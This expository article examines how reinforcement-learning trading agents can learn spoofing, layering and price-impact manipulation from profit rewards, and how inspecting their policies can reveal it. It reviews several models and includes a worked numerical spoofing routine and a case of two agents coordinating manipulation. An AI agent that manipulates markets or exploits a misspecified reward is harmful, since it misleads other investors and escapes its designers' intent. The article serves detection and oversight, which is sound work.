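# Detecting market manipulation by learning trading agents through inspection of their policies

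## Order books, manipulation and trading policies that learn

Market manipulation is conduct that artificially moves the price of a financial asset or gives other investors a false picture of supply and demand. Exchanges now run almost entirely on computers, and programs place many of the orders. Some of these programs learn their trading rules through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. When the reward is profit, such a program (a trading agent) can learn to manipulate the market without being told to. A supervisor or the firm that runs the agent can look for manipulation in the agent's orders or in its policy, the learned rule that turns market conditions into orders. Both approaches require some knowledge of how an exchange matches orders and how an agent learns.

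### The order book

An order book is the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price on an exchange. A trader adds to it with a limit order, which states a price and a quantity and waits until somebody accepts that price. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. Most exchanges execute the best-priced waiting order first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest. A full or partial execution is called a fill, and the owner can cancel the order until then.

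The small order book below is adapted from an example for the simulated market in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021).

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 101.10 | 15 |
| Sell | 101.04 | 20 |
| Sell | 101.03 | 8 |
| Buy | 101.01 | 3 |
| Buy | 100.99 | 11 |
| Buy | 100.98 | 18 |

The highest buying price, 101.01, is the bid, and the lowest selling price, 101.03, is the ask. The gap of 0.02 between them is the bid-ask spread, and their midpoint, 101.02, is often used as "the" price. A market order to buy 10 shares takes the 8 shares at 101.03 and 2 more at 101.04. The ask is then 101.04 and the midpoint 101.025, so the buyer has moved the price. A limit order to buy 10 shares at 101.01 would be cheaper, but it joins the queue behind the order for 3 shares already there and may never fill. If the trader who placed that earlier order cancels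 it, the bid drops to 100.99, so prices can also move without a trade.

Volume imbalance is the buy volume minus the sell volume at the best prices, divided by their sum. In this example it is (3 − 8) / (3 + 8) = −5/11, or about −0.45. It is close to −1 when nearly all the waiting volume is for sale and close to 1 when nearly all of it is buy orders. In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) call a book sell-heavy below −1/3, buy-heavy above 1/3 and neutral in between, so the book in this example is sell-heavy.

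Traders watch this number because it helps predict the next price move. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015) tested it on ten Nasdaq stocks, using data from all of 2014. Forecasts of the next move's direction improved on those of a model that ignored imbalance by about 50 to 60% for low-priced stocks, where the one-cent minimum price step is large relative to the price, and by about 10 to 30% for high-priced ones.

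Imbalance also correlates with how quickly orders fill. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, measured this on Nasdaq in April 2023. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived at a rate of 0.060 per second when the book was sell-heavy and 0.525 per second when it was buy-heavy. A limit order to sell at the ask had a 44% chance of a fill within five seconds in a sell-heavy book and a 58% chance in a buy-heavy one. These figures are averages over observed order books, so they do not prove that traders respond the same way to a manufactured imbalance, although traders who cannot tell that an imbalance is manufactured have little reason to respond differently.

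### Spoofing and other kinds of manipulation

Spoofing is placing orders one does not want filled, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose a trader owns 5 shares in the market above and wants to sell them at the ask instead of accepting the lower prices on the buy side.

1. The trader places a limit order to sell 5 shares at 101.03. The ask queue grows to 13 shares and the imbalance falls to (3 − 13) / (3 + 13), about −0.63.
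2. The trader places a second limit order, to buy 40 shares at 101.01, with no wish to own them. The imbalance jumps to (43 − 13) / (43 + 13), about 0.54, and a sell-heavy book has become buy-heavy.
3. Other traders take the new order for real demand and expect the price to rise. Some of them send market orders to buy, which fill the 8 shares at the front of the ask queue and then the trader's 5.
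4. The trader cancels the order for 40 shares.

The 5 shares sold for a total of 505.15. A market order would have sold 3 of them at 101.01 and 2 at 100.99, for a total of 505.01. The gain is only 14 cents, but a program can repeat the routine all day and in larger sizes.

The spoofer is at risk between steps 2 and 4, when a large market order to sell could fill the order for 40 shares and leave the spoofer with unwanted stock. The spoofer in the model of Wang and colleagues lowers this risk by placing the false orders one price step behind the best bid. Orders placed there don't count in the imbalance at the best prices, so they mislead only traders who look deeper into the book. In either position, spoofing works only if other traders use the book to make decisions.

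Wang and colleagues reproduce an alleged episode from a 2013 notice of the Financial Conduct Authority, the British market supervisor. The whole cycle took 0.6 seconds. The trader placed a series of large sell orders, which pushed the price down until the trader's real buy order filled. The trader immediately replaced the sell orders with large buy orders, which pushed the price up, and sold what they had just bought.

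Layering is spoofing with several false orders, typically placed at different prices. In its list of manipulative practices, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) describes both together as placing multiple or large orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, to bring about a trade on the other side, and then removing those orders.

In a pump-and-dump, a manipulator buys an asset to push its price up, then sells at the higher price. In the best-known form, the manipulator also spreads false good news about the asset. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) lets a trading agent do this through social-media posts. The European Commission also counts it as pump-and-dump when the manipulator attracts other buyers through further buying alone. This version leaves real trades behind, whereas spoofing leaves mostly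 cancelled orders.

Benchmark manipulation is trading at a loss, or with no other reason to trade, to move a reference price that determines what another holding pays. For example, a trader might hold a contract that pays 100,000 for every unit by which a share's closing price rises. If heavy buying just before the close lifts that price by 0.10, the contract pays an extra 10,000, so the trader profits even after losing 2,000 on the shares. This is usually called "marking the close" when the target is the closing price. Someone looking only at the share market would see some bad purchases, because the motive for them is in a different market.

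### Why a cancelled order proves little

Cancellations are far too common to be a useful sign of spoofing, although every spoofing episode ends in one. In the neutral Apple book of April 2023, García Arenas counted 7.0 new buy limit orders and 6.0 cancellations of buy orders a second. Market orders to sell, which could have filled those buy orders, arrived only 0.18 times a second.

Most of this has innocent explanations. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) gives the example of a trader who withdraws an order because the price has moved the wrong way. *Survival Models for the Duration of Bid-Ask Spread Deviations* (2014) mentions algorithms that keep replacing their orders to follow the market price, or that probe for trading interest the book does not show. A market maker, who earns the spread by offering to buy and sell at the same time, has to withdraw and replace its offers whenever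 the price shifts, or faster traders would profit from the outdated ones.

The order of a trader's actions distinguishes spoofing from other trading. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) illustrates this with eight actions. A trader who buys at the market price, places three buy orders just below the bid, sells at the market price and then cancels the three orders is plausibly spoofing, because the waiting orders propped up the price before the sale. If the trader instead places one buy order and cancels it, sells, places two more buy orders, buys at the market price and cancels the two, the eight actions are the same. But the two waiting buy orders now come before a purchase, where any effect on the price would hurt the trader. A detector therefore has to judge sequences of actions, and it needs data showing that one trader carried out the whole sequence.

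### How a trading agent learns

At each step, a reinforcement learning trading agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the market moves to a new state. The agent in Byrd's experiments is simple. Its state consists of up to seven yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it owns stock, whether it has unfilled orders and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It has six actions: buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the current price, renew that order, cancel all open orders, sell everything, or do nothing. Its reward is the gain or loss in dollars whenever it closes a position, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange.

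The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may name a single action or assign a probability to each. To improve the policy, many methods estimate a value function, the reward that will follow from a state or from an action taken in it. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the value is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where R is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, V(s′) is the value of that next state, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, the method that Byrd used, starts with arbitrary estimates of Q. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Over many repetitions a profit at the end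 of a sequence raises the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it.

The simplest way to store the result is a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Seven yes-or-no conditions give at most 128 states, so with six actions the table has at most 768 entries. A person can see what the agent will do in each state by finding the highest value in that row. The table's meaning is still not obvious, because no entry is labelled "spoof" and a manipulative routine is spread over several rows that the agent visits in sequence.

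A table stops being practical when the state contains exact prices and volumes, or when the agent can trade any quantity. It is then replaced by a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (weights) that takes the state as input and computes the output. The agents in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) learn by two standard methods of this kind, DQN and REINFORCE. In DQN, the network estimates the value of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly during training. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) uses a third method, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, in which one network chooses the quantity to trade and another estimates the value of that choice. An inspector can therefore examine a value function alongside the policy for only some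 of these agents. No individual weight in these networks corresponds to a market situation the way a row of a table does.

### What a reward of profit leaves open

Tsaknaki and colleagues judge their agent by its final cash flow, which they write as

X = −Σ vₜ S̃ₜ

Here vₜ is the quantity that the agent buys at step *t* (negative when it sells) and S̃ₜ is the price it pays or receives. The agent must start and finish with no holdings. The sum depends only on quantities and prices, and the agent's own earlier orders helped set those prices. An agent that drives the price up by buying and then sells at the top earns the same credit as one that correctly predicted a rise. The three authors connect this with reward misspecification, the general problem of an objective that does not fully capture what its designer wanted.

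The same holds for false orders. Suppose an agent with one share to sell receives a reward of 1 when its limit order fills. In García Arenas's figures for Apple, the chance of a fill within one second is about 0.10 when the book is sell-heavy and 0.19 when it is buy-heavy. A large buy order that tips the book from sell-heavy to buy-heavy is therefore worth roughly 0.09 to the agent, before discounting and before accounting for the risk that the large order itself fills. Learning adds that amount to the value of placing the large order, much as it would for any other useful action. Whether the total stays positive after all costs depends on the market and on the agent's tolerance for risk.

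A trading agent can learn to manipulate a market using only ordinary orders, so removing an explicit manipulation action does not prevent it. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, built spoofing into their model as an available strategy and studied when a trader would choose it. By contrast, the agent in the model of Cartea and colleagues has only ordinary orders of different sizes. It manipulates by placing a large order against its own aim, then an order that serves that aim. Byrd's agent, which had six ordinary actions, also learned to spoof a simulated market.

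An agent can learn to profit from false orders only if its training market reacts to them. In a replay of past prices, no one responds to the agent's orders, so a false order earns nothing and the agent has no reason to keep placing it. In a simulation with other traders who read the book, or on a live exchange, traders do respond, and the reward reinforces the behavior that caused the response.

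### The order record and the policy

A detector can thus examine both the trading record and the agent's policy. The record consists of orders, cancellations and trades. Its public version is anonymous, and Byrd notes that nobody can use it to trace two orders to the same trader, so any search for sequences of orders by one trader needs data that identify accounts. The policy is a table or a network, and can be examined together with the value function if the agent has one. Anyone with access to the policy can input a chosen state and see which action it outputs, even for states that have never arisen in the market. Only the record, however, shows what the agent actually did and how real traders responded.

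## When theory says a profit-maximising policy will manipulate

Two mathematical models give conditions under which manipulation is a trading agent's most profitable policy. In one, the agent profits because other traders react to its waiting orders, and in the other, because its purchases and sales move the price by different amounts. The agent has no private information about the asset in either model.

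### A market maker that can tilt the book

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), model a market maker that leaves its trading decisions to a learning algorithm. At each step the algorithm observes its inventory *q*, the number of shares it holds (negative if it has sold borrowed shares), and whether the book is sell-heavy, neutral or buy-heavy. It can place a limit order at the best price, either for one share or for a large quantity, trade one share with a market order, or do nothing. Each of the three order types can be a buy or a sell, so there are seven actions. Unfilled limit orders expire before the next step.

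A large buy order makes the book buy-heavy at the next step, and a large sell order makes it sell-heavy. Ordinary orders are too small to do this. For simplicity, at most one share of a large order can fill in the model.

The reward for one step is

u = Y − αq′²

where Y is the change in the market maker's wealth, q′ is its inventory after the action and α is its inventory aversion. A high α means that the market maker strongly dislikes holding shares or owing them. The price is as likely to rise as to fall, so a filled limit order gains half the bid-ask spread ϑ on average and a market order costs half of it. If pᵇ is the probability that a buy order at the bid fills within the step, and pᵃ the same for a sell order at the ask, the expected rewards are:

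| Action | Expected reward for one step |
|---|---|
| Limit order to buy, ordinary or large | pᵇϑ/2 − α[pᵇ(q + 1)² + (1 − pᵇ)q²] |
| Limit order to sell, ordinary or large | pᵃϑ/2 − α[pᵃ(q − 1)² + (1 − pᵃ)q²] |
| Market order to buy | −ϑ/2 − α(q + 1)² |
| Market order to sell | −ϑ/2 − α(q − 1)² |
| Nothing | −αq² |

Ordinary and large orders on the same side have the same immediate reward. They differ only in the book state they lead to, which affects later rewards through pᵇ and pᵃ.

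Holding shares brings risk and no expected gain, so the value function is highest at an inventory of zero. A market maker with shares therefore aims to sell, and one that owes shares aims to buy. For a market maker with shares, four thresholds in α determine the best action in each state:

| Inventory aversion | Best action when q > 0 |
|---|---|
| Below α₀ | Ordinary limit order to buy |
| Between α₀ and α₁ | Large limit order to buy |
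| Between α₁ and α₂ | Large limit order to sell |
| Between α₂ and α₃ | Ordinary limit order to sell |
| Above α₃ | Market order to sell |

The least averse market maker keeps buying to earn the spread, and the most averse one pays the spread to get rid of a share at once. Large sell orders come before ordinary ones in the table because they make the book sell-heavy, which delays the next sale. The thresholds vary with the inventory and the state of the book. Some can be negative, and the actions below them are then never chosen because α is always positive. For a market maker that owes shares, buying and selling are swapped.

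### The manipulative sequence and its two conditions

In the 2024 version of the work, Cartea and colleagues define manipulation as placing a large limit order against the agent's own aim and then, at the next step, an ordinary or large limit order that serves that aim. A market maker with shares to sell would manipulate by placing a large buy order followed by a sell order.

A policy contains this sequence only if two of its entries fit together. The large buy order has to be the best action in the current state (ω, q), where ω is the state of the book. A limit order to sell then has to be the best action in the state that follows, which is buy-heavy (BH) with the same inventory if the large order did not fill. Both are true when α lies between the larger of α₀(ω, q) and α₁(BH, q) and the smaller of α₁(ω, q) and α₃(BH, q), with any negative threshold counted as zero. If the large order did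 fill, the inventory in the buy-heavy thresholds is q + 1. These ranges can be empty, and two conditions on the fill probabilities guarantee that they are not:

- C1: pᵇ(BH) < pᵃ(BH). In a buy-heavy book, a buy order is less likely to fill than a sell order.
- C2: pᵃ(SH) < pᵇ(SH). In a sell-heavy book (SH), a sell order is less likely to fill than a buy order.

The theorem also requires that, as the book moves from sell-heavy through neutral to buy-heavy, sell orders fill more often and buy orders fill less often. C1 ensures that once the book is buy-heavy, the market maker sells instead of buying more. C2 ensures that the large buy order can be attractive.

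To estimate the fill probabilities, Cartea and colleagues placed imaginary one-share orders at the back of the queue in the Nasdaq data for April 2023 and checked whether each would have filled. Their figures for Apple within one second are:

| | Sell-heavy | Neutral | Buy-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy order at the bid | 0.2196 | 0.1499 | 0.1180 |
| Sell order at the ask | 0.1048 | 0.1286 | 0.1910 |

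C1 holds because 0.1180 is less than 0.1910, and C2 holds because 0.1048 is less than 0.2196. The values in both rows are also in the required order. So for some values of α, the best policy in Apple's book includes a manipulative sequence when a market maker has shares to sell in a sell-heavy book or has to buy in a buy-heavy one. In a neutral book, the theorem guarantees a manipulative sequence for only one of the two, the market maker with shares to sell or the one who has to buy. A third condition determines which, and for Apple it is the one with shares to sell.

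A two-step example with these figures shows where the profit comes from. Suppose the market maker holds 2 shares in a sell-heavy book, which stays sell-heavy unless a large order tilts it. The example ignores everything after the second step. Apple's average spread was 1.167 cents, so each filled limit order earns half of that, about 0.58 cents.

| Plan | Expected income (cents) | Expected penalty | Net result if α = 0.02 cents |
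|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sell, ordinary sell | 0.122 | 7.08α | −0.019 |
| Ordinary buy, ordinary sell | 0.189 | 9.84α | −0.007 |
| Large buy, ordinary sell | 0.240 | 9.54α | 0.049 |
| Ordinary buy, ordinary buy | 0.256 | 11.39α | 0.028 |

The two plans that buy and then sell differ only in the size of the first order. The smaller order leads to a small loss, while the larger one gives the best result of the four plans because the tilted book makes a sale in the second step more likely. The manipulative sequence is the best of these plans for any α between about 0.009 and 0.048 cents. A less averse market maker does better by buying twice, and a more averse one by selling twice.

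The market maker in this example also gains if its large order fills, since it earns half the spread at once and then has a good chance of selling the extra share. This differs from the usual picture of spoofing, so Cartea and colleagues call a manipulative sequence spoofing only when the agent does better if the large order does not fill. Otherwise they call it manipulation for a round trip, meaning a purchase and a sale that together earn the spread. They solved for the best policy of a market maker with 2 shares in a sell-heavy book and five-second steps. In Amazon's book, manipulation was optimal only when the market maker gained from a fill. In Cisco's book, both kinds occurred, with spoofing at the higher values of α.

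All six stocks in the study (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) satisfied C1 and C2 at time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. The conditions require only that sell orders fill more easily than buy orders when the book holds more buy orders, and the reverse when it holds more sell orders. Most markets in which traders follow the imbalance should pass, so the test does little to separate risky markets from safe ones. A market that fails may still be risky, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

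### The spread and the market's response

Manipulation stops being worthwhile as the spread shrinks to zero. Cartea and colleagues prove this with an upper limit on α₁, above which no manipulative sequence can be optimal. For a market maker with shares it is

[(pᵇ − pᵃ)ϑ/2 + ϑ/m] / [pᵃ(2q − 1) + pᵇ(2q + 1)]

where m is the smallest of the probabilities with which the book moves from one state to another, or stays where it is, in one step. The spread ϑ multiplies everything in the numerator, so the limit falls to zero with it. A market order then costs nothing and executes for certain, and the agent has no reason to wait for a limit order to fill or to risk a fill on the wrong side. Actual spreads don't reach zero, since market makers have to cover their costs and Nasdaq's minimum price step for these shares is one cent.

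Any α above the limit given by the same formula rules out manipulation, but in practice the limit is too high to be useful for clearing an agent. There are three possible next states, so m cannot exceed 1/3. For Apple in a sell-heavy book, with one share in inventory, the limit is therefore at least 4.7 cents, or four times the spread. The authors note that a market maker will not offer to trade at all unless α is orders of magnitude smaller than the spread.

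The model depends heavily on how other traders respond to the large order. That order has already expired when the market maker places the next one, so the order book has to stay imbalanced without it. Cartea and colleagues argue that other traders, after a short delay, add orders on the same side. They point out that in a buy-heavy book, more volume arrives in buy limit orders than in sell limit orders, about 464 versus 419 shares a second for Apple.

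Their own cancellation figures weaken the argument. In the same buy-heavy book, traders cancelled about 427 shares a second on the buy side and 304 on the sell side. Net additions were therefore 36 shares a second on the buy side and 115 on the sell side, which would make the book less buy-heavy over time. The other five stocks show the same pattern. These averages don't track what happens after one large order, so they don't refute the assumption, but they do leave it with little support.

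The result also holds under a weaker assumption, in which a large order produces the intended state with probability 1 − ε and each of the other two with probability ε/2. The large order must still make the intended state more likely than it would otherwise be, and the other two less likely. For most of the stocks, this condition allows a failure rate ε of between 0.2 and 0.5. For Cisco and Intel, it allows only 0.04 to 0.2, depending on the length of the step.

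These two stocks also have long queues. Starting from the average queues at one-second intervals, Apple's book needs about 620 extra shares at the bid to become buy-heavy, and Intel's needs about 3,700. A real market maker might have to buy much of such an order, but the one in the model never has to buy more than one share of it.

The model also omits two price effects. In the model, a buy order that fills earns half the spread on average, even in a sell-heavy book. But Gould and Bonart found that volume imbalance helps predict the next price move, so a share bought in a naturally sell-heavy book tends to lose value soon afterwards. This makes the large buy order less attractive than it is in the model. García Arenas considers an effect in the opposite direction. If the large order itself moved the price for a while, the round trip would earn more and manipulation would be more common. The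 balance between the two effects probably differs from one stock to another.

### Two market makers and a revised version

Cartea and colleagues also put two market makers into the same order book, one ten times as averse to inventory as the other. Large orders on opposite sides offset each other, while a single large order tilts the book for both. At first, they trained each algorithm alone, so neither policy accounted for the other. Each market maker started with 4 shares. Over 50 half-second steps in Amazon's book, the more averse one completed an average of 16.2 manipulative sequences and the less averse one 18.3.

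The results changed when the two kept learning while trading against each other. The more averse market maker then completed 1.2 sequences and the less averse one 15.2. In Cisco's book, the more averse one completed none and the other 14.9. The authors interpret this as coordination, in which one market maker tilts the book and the other takes advantage of the tilt. A detector that looked for the whole sequence in one trader's orders would clear the second market maker, even though it benefits from the manipulation.

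They also report that competition reduces manipulation when two separately trained market makers start with the same inventory. This finding is doubtful because the results for each market maker trading alone, which serve as the comparison, are inconsistent. For the more averse one, starting with 4 shares in Amazon's book and using one-second steps, the table gives both 14.78 and 18.52 sequences, although the two figures should describe the same situation. The numbers seem to be in the wrong columns, and when they are rearranged to be consistent, the reduction almost disappears.

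The 2025 thesis by García Arenas revises the model but keeps its main conclusion, that for every stock examined some range of α leads the algorithm to manipulate. The four thresholds can now coincide. If α₀ and α₁ are equal in some state, a large buy order is never the best action there, so the order of the thresholds alone does not guarantee a range of α in which the algorithm manipulates. The basic model now includes the uncertain response to a large order, which was an extension in 2023. García Arenas also allowed for a trend in the price, orders at several price levels, and more than one share of a large order being filled. Manipulation could still be optimal in each case.

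### Profit from the agent's own price impact

The model of Tsaknaki and colleagues has no order book and no false orders. The agent trades a quantity vₜ at each of T steps, and every trade moves the price:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + f(vₜ) + σξₜ

S̃ₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ

Sₜ is the market price and S̃ₜ is the price at which the agent trades. The random term ξₜ has a standard normal distribution, and σ is the volatility. The temporary impact κvₜ makes each trade more expensive but does not last. The permanent impact is

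f(v) = θ sign(v)|v|^δ, with δ between 0 and 1.

Because δ is below 1, permanent impact is concave, so doubling the size of a trade less than doubles its effect on the price. Splitting a purchase into many small trades therefore raises the price more than buying the same amount at once. An agent can exploit this by buying slowly and selling quickly, so that its purchases raise the price more than its sales lower it.

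The authors call such a profit dynamic arbitrage, using a definition from Huberman and Stanzl. Dynamic arbitrage exists if there is a series of trades that add up to zero, so that the agent ends with no holdings, and whose expected cash flow is positive. The expected cash flow is

E[X] = −[Σ f(vₜ)(vₜ₊₁ + … + v_T) + κ Σ vₜ²]

where the first sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1 and the second covers all T steps. The agent ends with nothing, so the trades that remain after step *t* add up to minus its holdings qₜ at that point. The formula therefore simplifies to

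E[X] = Σ f(vₜ)qₜ − κ Σ vₜ²

Each trade changes the value of everything the agent then holds, and each trade has a cost.

The paper uses T = 21, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. Suppose the agent buys 0.25 units at each of the first 14 steps and sells 0.5 units at each of the last 7, so it buys 3.5 units in total and sells them all. A purchase raises the price by 0.0001 × 0.25^0.1 = 0.00008706, and a sale lowers it by 0.0001 × 0.5^0.1 = 0.00009330. The agent's holdings after each purchase (0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 3.5) add up to 26.25. Its holdings after each sale (3.0, 2.5 and so on down to zero) add up to 10.5.

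| Component | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on holdings as purchases raise the price | 26.25 × 0.00008706 | +0.002285 |
| Loss on holdings as sales lower the price | 10.5 × 0.00009330 | −0.000980 |
| Temporary impact | 0.0003 × (14 × 0.25² + 7 × 0.5²) | −0.000787 |
| Expected cash flow | | +0.000518 |

The profit disappears if permanent impact is linear (δ = 1). The expected cash flow of any round trip is then (θ/2 − κ)Σvₜ², which is negative for these parameters. The same 21 trades would lose about 0.00066. In the concave case, the best plan with two trading speeds, according to the paper's formula, buys about 0.18 per step for 18 steps and sells about 1.10 per step for 3, with an expected cash flow of 0.00104.

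These profits are tiny compared with the noise from random price moves, which give the cash flow in the worked case a standard deviation of about 9.3σ. At a volatility of 0.002 this is 0.019, about 36 times the expected profit, so an agent would have to repeat the plan about 5,000 times before its average profit was twice the standard error. At a volatility of 0.0168 it would need more than 360,000 repetitions.

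### How the learning agent compared with a model-based trader

An opportunity for manipulation can exist without any trader being able to find it. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of searching. Their model-based trader knew the correct equations but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders, each split evenly over 21 steps. It then used a numerical optimiser to find the best round trip. The learning agent knew none of the equations and observed only its inventory, the step number and the price. It trained for 500 episodes with the DDPG method. The authors tested each resulting strategy on 1,000 new simulations, with the following average cash flows:

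| Volatility | Learning agent, 500 episodes | Model-based trader, 500 orders | Model-based trader, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |
| Intermediate (0.003) | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| High (0.0168) | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |

At low volatility the learning agent made a statistically significant profit (p = 0.001), but the model-based trader with 5,000 orders earned more than twice as much on average. With 500 orders the model-based trader lost money. At intermediate volatility the learning agent was again profitable (p = 0.01) and did better than both versions of the model-based trader. At high volatility the learning agent's average profit could easily have been luck (p = 0.40), and the model-based trader lost heavily. Even the best round trip calculated from the true parameters made no significant profit there.

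The model-based trader failed because its estimates were poor. The true δ was 0.1, but at high volatility the estimate from 500 orders was 0.99, which would make impact almost linear and leave nothing to exploit. Underestimating κ is probably the more costly error, because it makes large trades look cheaper than they are. The maximum trade was 15 units per step, and 20 steps at that size would cost 1.35 in temporary impact alone.

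The authors repeated the model-based procedure 100 times because its result depends on which orders it learns from. They count the version with 5,000 orders as profitable at intermediate volatility, but its cash flow differed significantly from zero in only 5 of the 100 repetitions, about as many as chance alone would produce. They report only one set of test results per volatility level for the learning agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much a different training run would have changed them.

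The agent's reward is another reason for caution. The reward at each step was Sₜvₜ − κvₜ² rather than the cash flow, and it is higher when the agent buys than when it sells. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one, where the rules forced it to close its position. The reward favours buying first even if there is nothing to manipulate. With the sign of the first term reversed, the agent sold first instead.

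The size of the purchases is better evidence than their direction. If the agent buys the same amount at each of the 20 steps, the round trip has a positive expected cash flow only when that amount is below about 0.14, although the agent could buy up to 15. The learned policy made money at the two lower volatilities, so its trades must have been small enough. The experiment shows that an agent that doesn't know the market model can end up with a profitable manipulative policy, but it is weaker evidence that a search for profit led the agent there.

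The high volatility level is based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018, and the two levels at which the agent succeeded are about six and eight times lower. On these results, the risk is greatest in calm markets.

### What a detector can use

A supervisor can check C1 and C2 without access to anyone's policy, because fill probabilities can be estimated from public order data. The result is a warning about the market, not about any particular agent. Since all six stocks passed, its main use is probably to show a firm that it must examine its own algorithm. A similar warning based on dynamic arbitrage would require a reliable estimate of δ, and the model-based trader's errors show how much data that takes.

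The theory is more useful as a test of a policy, because the manipulative sequence is precise enough for an inspector to search for it in the policy's choices, state by state. For dynamic arbitrage, the inspector can run the policy in a simulated market without trends or private information and measure its average cash flow over many round trips. A reliably positive result means the agent is earning money from its own effect on the price. The designer usually chooses α, so before training, the firm can solve the order-book model for a range of α values to see which make manipulation optimal.

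Such predictions hold only if the market keeps responding in the same way. In the order-book model, the fill probabilities stay the same however often the agent manipulates. García Arenas remarks that manipulative orders make volume imbalance less informative, which would give other traders a reason to rely on it less. Tsaknaki and colleagues also keep the impact function fixed, so no trader learns to sell to an agent that is slowly pushing the price up.

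The predictions of Cartea and colleagues also depend on the algorithm finding the optimal policy. Methods that store their values in a table, such as Q-learning, have been proven to do this under suitable conditions when one algorithm learns in a stable environment. Cartea and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee no longer applies when several algorithms learn at once. Agents built on neural networks generally have no such guarantee and may stop well short of the optimum. However, a policy can be far from optimal and still manipulate. At low volatility, the DDPG agent earned 0.0005 on average, compared with 0.0023 for the best round trip that the optimiser found with the true parameters.

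## Simulated trading agents that learned to manipulate

In a simulated market, an agent can trade thousands of times against other programs that respond to its orders. Researchers have used such markets to study manipulation, but some have built more of it into the agent than others. Manipulation is built in if the designers give the agent a manipulative action or a fixed false order, so that the agent learns only when or how to use it. It is emergent if the agent has ordinary actions and a reward for profit, and learns a manipulative routine by itself. Only emergent manipulation shows that a firm could end up with a manipulating agent by accident. Experiments with built-in manipulation can still show which markets make it profitable.

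### Spoofing as an available action

The 2015 model of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues specifies the most in advance. A trader manages a portfolio of two futures contracts, α and β, in a rising market and tries to reach a target level of growth. The possible levels form a grid with two rows and three columns, and the target is the top right cell. Buying α moves the trader up, buying β moves it to the right, and selling moves it back. An obstacle in the middle column represents poor liquidity, meaning too few people are willing to trade β for the trader's order to fill.

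The trader observes its own cell and whether the obstacle is in the top or bottom row, which gives eight states besides the target. Its nine actions are buying or selling either contract honestly, buying or selling either one by spoofing, and doing nothing. Spoofing moves the obstacle to the other row. The model contains no other traders, so this movement represents the market's whole reaction to a false order.

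The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move, whether honest or not, and 1 for reaching the target, with a discount factor of 0.95. The best policy was calculated with value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This method requires the rules of the market in advance, so the agent did not have to discover spoofing by trial and error.

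Spoofing was among the best actions in seven of the eight states, but in six of those an honest action was equally good. Spoofing was strictly better only in the top left cell with the obstacle immediately to the right, where it shortened the route to the target from four moves to two.

The authors then raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, as if a regulator had imposed a fine, and spoofing disappeared from the best policy. A short calculation explains the figure. If the trader keeps earning 1 per step at the target, arriving there is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. From the top left cell, the two routes then have these values, where *c* is the cost of a spoofing action:

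| Route | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest moves | −1 − 0.95 − 0.95² − 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ × 20 | 12.58 |
| One spoofing purchase, one honest purchase | −*c* − 0.95 + 0.95² × 20 | 17.10 − *c* |

Spoofing stops being worthwhile once *c* exceeds 4.52, so the fine only has to cancel the advantage of spoofing. But the model imposes it on every spoofing action. If a regulator caught one in ten, the fine on top of the ordinary cost would have to be about 35 instead of 3.5 to deter a risk-neutral trader equally.

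Making the market's reaction less certain seemed to deter spoofing less well. Spoofing remained among the best actions in some states even when the obstacle moved only 10% of the time. But in several of these states the path ahead is clear wherever the obstacle is, so the false order makes no difference and spoofing ties with the honest action, which has the same cost. These ties are weak evidence that uncertainty fails to deter spoofing.

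The paper models pinging similarly. A fast trader places orders inside the bid-ask spread and cancels them almost immediately to detect large hidden orders. Pinging was optimal in every state the trader could observe, and a cost of 4.91 per action eliminated it.

A separate simulation used closing prices of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ Composite indexes over 92-day periods. Buying and holding earned 5.83% on average, honest trading 6.85% and spoofing 7.68%. Past closing prices cannot react to a new order, so the extra profit from spoofing must come from a benefit assumed in the simulation. The standard deviations for honest trading and spoofing are identical to six decimal places, as they would be if the simulation added a fixed amount to the honest trader's profit.

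The researchers identified manipulation by the name of the action the agent chose. They acknowledge that they selected grids in which manipulation could be optimal, and that it might not be optimal in others. The model is therefore mainly of historical interest as evidence about learning agents, but its calculation of a deterrent fine still applies to any agent that weighs costs against rewards.

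### A fixed false order and a learned price

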